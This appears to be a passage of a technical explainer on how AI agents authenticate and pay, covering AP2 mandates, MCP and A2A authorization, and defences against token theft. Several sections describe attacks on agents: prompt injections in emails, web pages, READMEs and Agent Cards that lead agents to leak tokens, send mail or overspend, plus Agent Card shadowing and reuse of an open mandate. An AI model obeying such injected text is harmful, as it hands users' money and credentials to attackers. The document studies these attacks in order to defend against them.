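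2. A trusted surface shows Ana the terms. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved. Ana confirms with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.

3. The assistant fills a basket, and the merchant signs an offer of one pair for $199.

4. The assistant signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the merchant's offer.

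5. The assistant sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to Ana's credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment token for this purchase.

6. The assistant sends this token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the mandates and starts the payment.

7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. It then returns a signed receipt, as does the merchant.

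In shortened form, these are the constraints in the open Payment Mandate:

```
"constraints": [
  {
    "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD",
    "min": 0,
    "max": 20000
  },
  {
    "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": ["merchant_1"]
  },
  {
    "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxb..."
  }
]
```

And these are the main parts of the closed one:

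```
"transaction_id": "NivWhu...",
"payee": "merchant_1",
"payment_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": 19900 }
```

The credential provider first checks that a party it trusts signed the open mandate and that the mandate hasn't expired. It then checks that the key named in the open mandate signed the closed one, and that the closed mandate contains a hash of the open one. This stops the assistant from pairing the purchase with a more generous mandate from another errand. Finally, the provider checks each constraint. The amounts are in cents:

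0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000

The currency and the payee match too, so the payment can go ahead. If the sneakers cost $201, the amount would be 20,100 cents, and the provider would have to refuse.

The merchant runs a similar check on the goods. If Ana had asked for red or blue shoes and a pair of socks, the merchant would have to check that the basket meets each requirement, with no item counted twice or left over. With selective disclosure, the assistant can reveal only the colour it is buying, so the merchant doesn't learn what else Ana would have accepted. Her price limit isn't in the Checkout Mandate, which may matter if the merchant would otherwise raise the price to $200.

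If a verifier doesn't recognise a constraint, it must treat the check as failed, and it can ask for Ana to approve the purchase herself. The draft by Diaconu and colleagues instead tells organisations to ignore claims they don't understand. Ignoring a claim is safe if it would give an agent more access, but not if it was supposed to restrict the agent.

The specification is still unclear about units of money. It defines the limits of an amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. The separate constraint for a total budget doesn't mention cents, and its example is 1000.00. Two companies that read these differently could disagree about Ana's limit by a factor of a hundred.

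### Who signs for Ana?

The table above lists Ana as a signer, but she may not have her own key. AP2 offers two ways to sign a mandate on her behalf.

One approach uses a verifiable credential that the user gets from an issuer such as her bank. Her wallet app holds the private key and signs the mandates after she approves them. A merchant that trusts the bank can then accept mandates for many agents without knowing the companies behind those agents.

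The other method relies on the company that provides the agent. The company shows Ana the terms in its software and signs the mandate with its own key, which AP2 requires it to keep inaccessible to the language model. This is simpler because Ana doesn't need a credential, but each merchant has to decide which agent companies to trust. The mandate proves only that the company claims to have Ana's consent. The only signature on the open mandate is the company's, and the company has an interest in the outcome if Ana later denies having agreed. AP2's examples of open mandates use this method.

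### Buying the same thing twice

AP2 is designed to treat every language model as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. A malicious web page can still persuade a shopping assistant to buy overpriced sneakers, but the constraints in the signed mandate limit how much the user can lose.

This cap may not hold if the assistant uses an open mandate more than once. It could sign two closed mandates for $199 each and present them to the merchant at the same time. Both would pass the check against the $200 limit, and Ana would pay $398. AP2 forbids the assistant from using the open mandate again unless it gets a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Ordinary code around the model has to enforce this rule, so the protection depends partly on the agent's developer. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject a second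 purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

For repeat purchases, Ana can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. She might allow one payment a month for a year, up to a total of $1,000. Unlike the separate ceilings in Prakash's tokens, this budget requires whoever checks it to add up the earlier payments. The total is reliable only if the same company sees every payment or the companies share their records.

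The mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute. A card network could compare the goods Ana authorised with those the merchant charged for. AP2 leaves the networks to decide who bears the loss. It also doesn't yet cover a shopping agent that passes its mandate to another agent. Its sample programs use mock payment companies, so they show the sequence of messages but not how the protocol performs with real money or attackers.

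### Proof of the agent's identity

A mandate shows what an agent may buy, but not which agent it is. The merchant can use the public key in Ana's open mandate to check that the right key signed the closed mandate, but can't tell from the key whether the agent comes from a well-known company or a hobbyist. AP2's designers consider this acceptable because the constraints should hold even for an untrustworthy agent, and they leave identification to the system that handles the rest of the purchase. A merchant may want to identify an agent much earlier, when it starts browsing the site, before it has presented a mandate.

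Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to let merchants tell recognised shopping agents from other automated traffic. A participating agent signs its requests to a merchant's website with a private key, and the merchant looks up the matching public key to check the signature. The signature also covers the site's address, a time limit and a one-time value, so a thief can't reuse it at another shop.

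This signature doesn't prove that Ana approved a particular purchase. A merchant that wants to know who is shopping and what Ana allowed needs both an identity check and a mandate.

### Amazon's block on Muse

A dispute in September 2026 showed what happens without verifiable credentials or signed payment mandates. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that handles email, payments and shopping, on 8 September, and less than two weeks later Amazon blocked it from shopping on Amazon.com. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had previously asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely. *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* (Fielding, 2026) also reports that Amazon called Muse a safety risk.

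Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* gives both companies' accounts of Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Amazon said that Meta hadn't asked for permission, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' log-in details. Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a user told it to. Meta had previously said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. According to Meta, Muse also asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online.

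The two accounts of the passwords could both be true, because Meta can store a password where the language model can't read it and still use it to log in as the customer. Either way, Muse impersonates the customer, and Amazon can't check Meta's safeguards from its side.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in each web request, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Meta's Muse agent didn't send one. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine calls Amazon's rule a pragmatic first step but considers the text weak evidence of identity. Any program can copy the text, whereas producing a signature like the one in Visa's protocol requires a private key. The piece attributes the dispute to the lack of a widely adopted protocol for identifying agents across companies.

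A signature would have dealt with Amazon's complaint about identification, and a mandate could have shown what a customer wanted to buy, but neither would have obliged Amazon to let Muse in. Bishop describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship. Amazon has its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

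The law is also unsettled. Amazon sued Perplexity, another AI company, over its shopping agent in 2025. Digital Trends reports that a recent ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law but left room for claims based on its terms of service. SC Media reports that the court dismissed the case but did not stop Amazon from blocking agents that break those terms. Amazon said it was in talks with Meta and declined to comment on possible legal action.

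## What do the agent protocols MCP and A2A require?

Agents and services also need an agreed way to request and send credentials, and two open protocols provide much of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give work to another. In Ana's errand, the assistant could ask the mail agent for invoice 4471 over A2A, and the mail agent could read the invoice from her mailbox over MCP.

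Open-source projects publish the MCP and A2A specifications, which are not IETF standards. Both specifications take most of their security rules from OAuth and other web standards. They distinguish between what software "must" do and what it "should" do, and developers may depart from a "should" if they have a good reason.

### Where MCP's authorization rules apply

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, such as `read_message`, and a client is the part of an agent that connects to it. The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP's *Authorization* rules treats the MCP server as an OAuth resource server and the mail agent as an OAuth client. The authorization server can belong to the mail provider or to another company.

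Authorization is optional in MCP. If a server supports it and clients connect over HTTP, both sides should follow the rules below.

Many MCP servers instead run on the user's own computer, where the client starts them as local programs and exchanges text with them directly. Local servers should take credentials from their environment rather than use the OAuth rules. In practice this often means an API key in a settings file, so the problems with API keys that NIST criticises remain. A local server also runs with the same privileges as the client, so a malicious one could read Ana's files without a token. MCP's companion guide, *Security Best Practices*, requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and ask for approval before running it.

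### Finding the authorization server

An app that works with one bank can have the address of the bank's authorization server built in. A general-purpose agent may connect to a server that its developer has never heard of, so it has to find the address itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. The mail agent sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the status code 401 and may include the address of a metadata document. If the address is missing, the agent looks for the document in standard places on the server.

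2. The document lists one or more authorization servers, and the agent chooses one.

3. The agent fetches that authorization server's own metadata. This gives the server's identifier (the issuer), the addresses for log-in and tokens, and whether the server supports PKCE. If the metadata doesn't mention PKCE, the agent must stop.

4. The agent compares the issuer in the metadata with the issuer whose address it used to find the document. If the two differ, it must discard the document.

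The last check stops a fraudster from publishing metadata on his own site and labelling it as the mail provider's.

Discovery also creates a new risk, because the agent fetches addresses that strangers supply. A malicious MCP server could supply an address inside the agent's own network, such as one where a cloud computer keeps its credentials. The agent would fetch it and might reveal part of the result in an error message. The best-practice guide requires developers of server-side clients to take precautions, and recommends refusing unencrypted connections and private network addresses.

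### Registering an agent with a stranger

The mail agent also needs a client identifier before Ana can log in. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that the agent use an existing registration if it has one. Otherwise, the agent should use the address of a metadata document as its identifier. The authorization server then checks that the document contains the identifier and redirect address from the agent's request. Diaconu and colleagues also build on this method.

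The older alternative is dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself automatically and gets an identifier. The July revision deprecates this method but keeps it for servers that don't support metadata documents. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), deprecated features stay in the specification for at least a year.

The newer method is defined in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), an adopted but unfinished OAuth draft. Version 02 came out on 6 July, but MCP's revision three weeks later still refers to version 00.

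A metadata document shows that whoever wrote it controls a web domain, but not which program is running on Ana's laptop. Suppose malware on the laptop gives the mail agent's document as its own identifier and requests that the authorization code be sent to a local address. Ana sees the mail agent's real name on the consent page and approves, and the malware receives the code. The authorization server must display the host name it will send the code to, and should warn the user if that host is their own computer. Neither measure helps if Ana doesn't know what the real agent's page should look like.

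A client that has a registered identifier and secret must store them with the name of the authorization server that issued them, and must not use them with any other server. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a blog post by the security vendor Tigera, explains that this rule prevents a client from presenting its credentials to the wrong authorization server. Clients that use metadata documents don't need the rule because every authorization server can look up the document at the same address.

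### How a stored approval can be misused

Dynamic registration makes one attack easier. Suppose a company called Mailbridge runs an MCP server that connects agents to several mail providers. Mailbridge uses the same client identifier with Ana's provider for every agent.

1. Ana connects her own agent through Mailbridge and approves Mailbridge on the provider's consent page. The provider stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again.

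2. A fraudster registers his own program with Mailbridge and gives his website as the redirect address.

3. He sends Ana a link that starts a log-in for his program. Her browser opens the provider's page, which finds the cookie and skips the consent page.

4. The provider sends an authorization code to Mailbridge. Mailbridge then creates a code of its own and sends it to the fraudster's website.

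5. The fraudster exchanges this code for a token and reads Ana's mail through Mailbridge.

Mailbridge is a confused deputy here even if no language model is involved. To prevent the attack, it must ask Ana to approve each new client on its own page before it sends her to the provider. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect address. The provider can't do this for Mailbridge, because it can't tell the two clients apart.

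### Tokens for one server only

The mail agent must include the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter, which Campbell and colleagues defined for OAuth, both when it sends Ana to log in and when it exchanges the resulting code for a token. Each MCP server must refuse any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. This keeps a dishonest server from reusing the mail agent's token at another MCP server.

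The agent must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that tying a token to one audience works only if the authorization server supports it. An MCP server that uses an authorization server without this support therefore needs another way to check whom a token is for.

A related rule forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a client's token to another service. Mailbridge must not accept a token for Ana's mail provider from the mail agent and pass it on. The mail agent must send a token issued for Mailbridge, and Mailbridge must obtain a separate token from the provider.

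The best-practice guide gives several reasons why Mailbridge shouldn't forward tokens unchecked. A thief with a stolen token could use Mailbridge as a relay to extract mail. Mailbridge might be unable to read the token, so it couldn't tell clients apart. The provider's log could show the wrong program as the source of the requests, and any limits that depend on the token's audience would fail.

With separate tokens, the provider can identify Mailbridge as the caller, but it may not be able to identify the mail agent that made the original request. MCP's core rules don't require the second token to name that agent. To name it, Mailbridge would need something like the nested `act` claim.

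### Checking who answered

An agent that uses many MCP servers also uses many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the agent is tricked into sending the attacker's server an authorization code that an honest server issued.

Suppose the mail agent connects to a malicious MCP server and sends Ana to the attacker's authorization server, which redirects her browser to her real mail provider. She logs in there, and the provider returns an authorization code to the agent. The agent still treats the attacker's server as the source of the code, so it sends the code there, along with the secret for the PKCE check. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack because the attacker now has both the code and the secret and can exchange them for a token.

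To prevent this, the agent must record the issuer before it opens the browser. The reply includes an `iss` value identifying the server that produced the code, and the agent checks that this value matches its record character for character. In this case, the `iss` value identifies the mail provider but the agent recorded the attacker's server, so the agent must not send the code to anyone.

Authorization servers "should" include `iss` but aren't required to, which leaves a weakness. If the mail provider omits it and its metadata doesn't indicate support for it, the agent is allowed to proceed, and the attack works. The MCP project expects to make `iss` mandatory in a later revision.

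Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes clarify how known OAuth practices apply when a client deals with many servers and companies, and that none of them introduces a new kind of authorization. Tigera likewise calls the work for developers "real but bounded". Building on OAuth makes the rules easier to trust than a new protocol would be, but they also inherit OAuth's limits, including its reliance on whatever scopes each service defines.

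### Asking for more permission during a task

Suppose the mail agent has a token with the scope `mail:read` and has found the invoice. Ana now asks it to write to Birch Ltd that the payment is on its way. The agent calls the `send_message` tool, and the server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="mail:send",
    resource_metadata="anas-mailbox-metadata",
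    error_description="Permission to send mail required"
```

A 401 reply means that the token is missing or invalid, while this 403 reply means that the token is valid but doesn't permit the action. The agent then goes through what MCP calls the step-up flow:

1. It reads the missing scope from the reply. The server should list everything the operation needs at once, so that Ana doesn't have to approve one scope after another.

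2. It combines the missing scope with the scopes it requested earlier.

3. It opens Ana's browser at the authorization server and asks for the combined set. If she approves, it gets a new access token.

4. It repeats the call. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the agent should give up.

An agent can therefore start with little access and ask for more when a task requires it. Ana can also better judge the request for `mail:send`, because she sees it just after asking the agent to send a reply.

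### Why permissions accumulate

The second step matters because the new token replaces the old one. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes what happened when a client requested only the missing scope. Its author, Soormally, works for WunderGraph, which makes software for connecting services, and was testing the company's MCP server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library.

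The client started with permission to read employee records. When it tried to update one, the server required the write scope. The client requested only that scope and got a token that could write but no longer read. Its next request needed the read scope, so the client requested that and lost the write scope. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for approval each time.

Earlier rules expected the server to prevent this by listing the client's existing scopes along with the missing one. Soormally objected that a server would then have to keep track of what each client already had, and that its reply would no longer describe what the operation needs. He proposed that the client keep track instead. The July revision does it this way:

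*S*(next request) = *S*(earlier requests) ∪ *S*(missing)

The proposals for delegation between agents compute permissions with an intersection, which can't add any. Step-up requests instead take the union of the earlier scopes and the new ones. Once the mail agent has sent one reply, it therefore asks for `mail:send` at every later step-up, even if it only needs permission to label a message. If it later opens an email with a prompt injection, the attacker can try to make it send mail as well as read it. With a separate token for each operation, the agent would have had to ask Ana again before sending.

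The step-up flow has no step for giving up a scope. The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so MCP has no end-of-task event that could trigger a reset. Developers can still limit how many scopes an agent accumulates. An authorization server may grant less than the agent requests, and it should issue short-lived access tokens. A client could also request a narrower token after sending the reply.

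The specification is inconsistent about which scopes to accumulate. One passage refers to scopes the user has already granted, but the step-up instructions refer to scopes the client has requested. If Ana refused permission to delete mail, a client that followed the step-up instructions literally would ask for that permission again at the next step-up.

The first request can also be too broad. If the server's initial 401 reply doesn't specify a scope, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. The best-practice guide reasons that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, so the authorization server and the user should decide. The list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the guide describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

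It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a post on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, that the editor offered no way to approve an additional scope, so users had to log out and start again. Someone who replied offered to pass this on to the team but had trouble finding an MCP server that used scopes in this way. All the servers they used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account. This is one person's experience from before the July revision, but if it is typical, many agents already have all of their users' permissions and never reach the step-up flow.

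### Letting an employer decide

At work, Ana may need her assistant to use a dozen services. Under the ordinary rules, she has to log in and approve the assistant at each one, and so does every colleague. The company's security staff can't see what everyone has approved, and an employee may connect a private account by mistake.

MCP's optional Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves these decisions to the employer's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications. It uses the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), also known as Cross App Access. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) define this grant in an adopted OAuth draft of the same name. Version 04 of the draft dates from May and expires on 22 November.

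Suppose Ana asks her assistant to look up a ticket in her employer's project tracker, which another company runs. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page describes this process:

1. Ana logs in to the assistant with her work account. The identity provider gives the assistant an ID token, which confirms who she is, and the assistant keeps it.

2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for the tracker. This is a form of token exchange.

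3. The identity provider checks the employer's policy. It may consider Ana's department and role, and whether the company has approved the tracker. If the policy doesn't allow the access, the process ends here.

4. Otherwise, the identity provider signs an ID-JAG and returns it.

5. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server. That server verifies the signature, audience and expiry time, finds Ana's account and applies its own rules.

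6. The tracker's authorization server issues an access token, and the assistant uses it to look up the ticket.

The payload of the ID-JAG could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "tracker-login",
  "client_id": "assistant-at-tracker",
  "resource": "tracker-mcp-server",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "jti": "f20b7a"
}
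```

The ID-JAG's audience is the tracker's authorization server, not the MCP server that holds the tickets, so the assistant can't use it to read tickets directly. The assistant can't send the ID token to the tracker either, because that token's audience is the assistant itself. Parecki and colleagues chose this design so that the tracker keeps control of its own access tokens. The tracker can grant less access than the employer allows, or none.

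The `client_id` identifies the assistant at the tracker, so the employer can let one company's assistant use the tracker and exclude another's. The assistant may have a different identifier at the identity provider.

Ana never sees a consent page for the tracker. This spares her a dozen prompts, but the ID-JAG proves only that her employer's policy allows the assistant to use the tracker for her. It doesn't prove that she asked for this ticket or knew the assistant would look there. The MCP project considers user consent the better model for consumers, and offers the extension for companies, which have the right to decide who may use their data.

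The Model Context Protocol project has declared the extension stable and named Okta as the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and services such as Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear also support it. These reports of adoption come from the companies involved and don't include measurements of how well the system works. The extension is useful only if the identity provider, the agent and the service all support it, so an interest group within the project is collecting reports of incompatibilities.

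No employer sets a policy for Ana's personal accounts. Parecki and colleagues note that the same method could work for consumers, but her bank and mail provider would both have to accept logins from the same identity provider and trust it to decide which agents get access.

### What an A2A Agent Card contains

In A2A, an agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a JSON document that other agents can fetch. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields in version 1.0, including the agent's name, description, provider, abilities and connection addresses. The `security_schemes` field specifies how a caller can authenticate. The mail agent might accept an OAuth token or require mutual TLS, in which both programs prove their identities with certificates when they connect.

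The assistant reads the card, obtains a suitable credential by a method outside A2A, and sends it in the header of each request. Version 1.0 of A2A brought the OAuth options closer to current security advice. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, this version dropped the implicit and password grants and added a field to show that an agent requires PKCE. It also added a flow for devices without a convenient browser, where the user approves access on another device.

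The card specifies which kind of credential the assistant must present, but it doesn't grant any permission. The mail agent still has to decide what that credential allows.

### What a signature on the card proves

The assistant fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the mail agent. A post on A2A from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes two attacks that Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the connection address, so the assistant sends Ana's request to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples, which the assistant's language model may read and follow.

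A provider can sign the card to prevent such changes. Before signing, the provider converts the card to a standard form, because two JSON documents with the same content but different spacing or field order would have different hashes. A fraudster who changes the address would need the provider's private key to sign the card again. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the open-source agent framework AG2, adds that a signature stops an attacker from deleting a log-in requirement or adding abilities the agent doesn't have.

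As with verifiable credentials, the assistant still has to know whose key signed the card, since a fraudster can put hidden instructions in his own card and sign it. A signature also doesn't show that the mail agent has the abilities listed on its card. AG2 makes signing and checking optional, and a developer can turn on either one alone, but a signed card doesn't protect an assistant that doesn't check signatures.

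### Permission to see and change a task

When the assistant asks for the invoice, the mail agent creates a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a task has an identifier, a state, a history and any results. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines operations for reading, listing and cancelling tasks, among others.

The mail agent may serve thousands of people at once. If it treated a task's identifier as proof of permission, another customer's assistant could guess or find the identifier of Ana's task and read her invoice. The specification therefore requires an agent to check the caller's authorization on every operation and to return only the tasks that the caller may access, even when the caller asks for a list of all tasks. The same risk applies to MCP servers' identifiers for shopping carts or unfinished jobs, and the best-practice guide forbids treating possession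 of one as authentication.

A2A doesn't define who may access which task. The mail agent's developer could limit access to the assistant that created the task, to all of Ana's agents, or to everyone at her company. Any of these can comply with the protocol, so the assistant can't infer from the A2A version number who else can read the invoice.

### When an agent needs another credential

Suppose the email says only that invoice 4471 is available on Birch Ltd's customer website, which requires a log-in. The mail agent can pause the task and set its state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The assistant then asks Ana for access or, if it is working for another agent, passes the request to that agent. Once the mail agent has the credential, it can continue the same task.

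The A2A specification recommends delivering the credential through a secure channel outside the conversation. If sent in an ordinary message, the credential could end up in the task's history, be visible to a language model, or be copied by any agent in between.

The protocol lets an agent signal that a task needs a credential, but it has no common format for stating what the credential should allow. One mail agent might ask for a token that can download a single invoice, and another might ask for Ana's password to the website. The assistant also has no standard way to tell from the pause whether the request is reasonable, and a compromised mail agent could use such pauses to collect credentials it doesn't need.

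### Rules for individual tasks

A2A lets each agent's developer decide what an authenticated caller may ask the agent to do. The mail agent would need its own rules to let Ana's assistant search for invoices but not delete mail. A credential that states narrower permissions, such as the Agent Identity Protocol's chained token, would help only if the mail agent's developer had added support for it.

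Cisco started AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. AGNTCY's identity service provides task-based access control. The service lists the tasks that each agent or MCP server offers, such as individual tools. An administrator writes rules that allow or deny a caller particular tasks, and can require human approval for some. The calling agent gets a token from the identity service, which checks the rules when the other agent receives the call.

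The mail agent could then accept `find_invoice` from the assistant but not `delete_message`, which is more precise than a general permission to use the mail agent. But a rule that names a task doesn't limit the values the assistant passes to it, so permission to use `read_message` would cover every message, not only message 83. Both agents also have to rely on the same identity service, which is easier to arrange within a company than between Ana's assistant and a mail provider it has just found.

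The table compares the two protocols, assuming that an MCP server has chosen to support authorization:

| | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | How a client finds the authorization server; PKCE; the `resource` parameter; no token passthrough | The format of the Agent Card; an authorization check on every task operation; a state for tasks that need another credential |
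| Recommended | Short-lived tokens; `iss` in every log-in reply; few scopes at first, with earlier ones kept at each step-up | Checking the signature on a card; delivering further credentials outside A2A messages |
| Left open | Whether to use authorization at all; what each scope allows; when a client should give up a scope | Whose signatures to trust; who may access a task; what each caller may ask an agent to do |

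## What happens when a credential is stolen or must be withdrawn?

An agent that uses MCP or A2A sends its access token with each request, usually as a bearer token. Flanagan compares bearer tokens to cash because a thief can use them too. Ana may also want to cancel a token that nobody has stolen, for example because she has paid Birch Ltd by cheque.

### Why agents are likely to leak tokens

An ordinary calendar app keeps its token where only its own code reads it. An agent's token may be in a settings file that the language model can open, or in the text that the model is processing. An attacker can then steal the token without breaking into anything, by sending Ana an email with a prompt injection that tells the model to find the token and include it in a reply.

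*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that holds a token for the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent reads instructions that an attacker has hidden in a project's README file, and pushes code to a public repository. The paper calls this pattern "authorization by exposure", because the developer enables the agent to act by giving it a reusable secret. If the agent is misled even once into revealing the secret, the thief can use it from his own computer long after the agent has finished. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, that found credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3 percent.

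A stolen token often allows more than the agent needed. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Notion, and found six with excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions that covered 50 operations, although its tools needed only 32. The service also can't easily spot the thief because, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, all actions that a scope permits look alike to the server.

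### Proof of possession

A sender-constrained token is useless to a thief who has only the token. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to create such tokens, which is an IETF standard. For Ana's payment, it works like this:

1. The assistant's software generates a key pair. It should store the private key where programs can use it to sign but can't copy it, such as in a security chip.

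2. When the software requests an access token, it attaches a proof, which is a short JWT that contains the public key and is signed with the private key. The bank's authorization server verifies the signature and puts a hash of the public key in the access token.

3. To order the transfer, the software creates a new proof for this one request. It includes the request's method and address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the access token *t*:

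   *ath* = Base64url(SHA-256(*t*))

4. The software sends the access token and the proof to the payment system.

5. The payment system verifies the proof's signature. It then checks that the public key matches the hash in the access token, that `ath` matches the token, and that the method, address and time are right.

6. The payment system can also store the identifier and reject any later request that uses it again.

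With short names and values, the proof could look like this:

```
{ "typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "jwk": "assistant-public-key" }

{
  "jti": "8d2f51",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "anas-bank-payments/transfers",
  "iat": 1796119260,
  "ath": "k3Vd8q..."
}
```

A thief who copies the token from a log can't create a proof for it. If he copies a proof as well, he can use the pair only with the same method and address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the bank accepts the proof. The check in step 6 prevents this reuse, but the standard makes it optional. A large service may have many servers behind one address, and they may not share a record of the identifiers they have seen.

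The client sets the time in the proof, so whoever controls the client can prepare proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates proofs on a work computer and takes them to another machine, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. To prevent this, a server can require each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the server has supplied.

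### Signing more of the request

A DPoP proof covers the request's method and address, excluding any parameters at the end. It doesn't cover the body, where the assistant would state the amount and the payee. Someone who could alter the request in transit could change $240 to $2,400, and the proof would still be valid. Encrypting the connection normally prevents this. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the proof simple.

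The proposal that the OAuth working group discussed on 14 September 2026 would instead use HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. The sender lists the parts it has signed, and the receiver reconstructs the same text and verifies the signature. The list can include a hash of the body, so that changing the amount would invalidate the signature. Programs between the sender and the receiver may legitimately rewrite parts of a request, so both sides need exact rules for turning the request into the signed text. Fett and colleagues wanted to avoid that difficulty. The proposal is an individual draft, whereas developers can use DPoP today.

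Neither method helps if the forged invoice misleads the assistant, because its software then signs the payment to the fraudster as usual. An attacker who runs malicious code inside that software may be unable to copy the private key, but he can use it to sign whatever he likes while the assistant is online.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Another approach is to keep the credential in a separate program that performs operations for the agent, as Sweeney's delegation server does. Yu and colleagues call such a program a custodian, and their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) ties each use of a stored secret to an operation that the user has approved:

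1. The assistant proposes an operation *o*, such as a transfer of $240 to Birch Ltd's account. It refers to Ana's bank token by a label that is worthless to a thief.

2. The custodian generates a single-use random value *r* and sends *o* and *r* to Ana's phone.

3. Software that the model can't influence shows Ana the operation. If she approves, her passkey, a key pair that her phone protects, signs this value:

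   *β* = H(*label* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

The symbol ‖ joins values together, and *label* is a fixed text that marks the purpose of the signature. In the same step, the passkey produces a secret value. The phone derives a key from this value and sends that key to the custodian.

4. The custodian checks that *r* is unused and the approval hasn't expired, recomputes *β* and verifies the signature. It then uses the key from Ana's phone to unlock the bank token, orders the transfer and returns the bank's answer to the assistant.

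If the assistant changes the amount after Ana has approved it, H(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. A thief who copies the custodian's disk can't read the bank token, because the key to unlock it comes from Ana's passkey.

In a test on one machine, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The test used a simulated passkey, so the figure excludes the seconds Ana needs to read and confirm the request. She can avoid repeated prompts by approving an operation for unlimited use until a certain time, but the custodian must then keep the key available until that time. Anyone who takes over the custodian while it is using the token can read the token from memory. Yu and colleagues give mathematical proofs of the protocol's security, assuming the phone displays the operation faithfully, and leave machine-checked proofs for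 later. They also acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if Ana approves it.

MiniScope asks for approval less often. The agent holds only a token for its current session, while a proxy between the agent and the services keeps the user's real credentials. Before a task, the agent submits a plan. The proxy works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes the plan needs and asks the user to grant any that are missing. It then checks each call against the user's permissions and forwards permitted calls with the real credentials. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, an agent that may read mail opens a message telling it to reply and then delete the message. The agent adds both steps to its plan, but the request for permission to delete mail makes the user suspicious, and the user refuses.

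These checks added 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with requests that a language model wrote based on ten real applications, and they simulated users' answers to the prompts. They exclude attacks that stay within the granted permissions. If Ana has allowed the assistant to send mail, MiniScope won't stop an injected instruction from changing the recipient.

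The password manager 1Password can log Claude in to websites that offer only a log-in page. According to the company's description, reported in Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*, 1Password tells the user which log-in Claude is requesting and why, then enters the password directly into the page once the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The company says the password never enters the model or its memory, that 1Password then checks that the page hasn't exposed it, and that access ends when the task ends.

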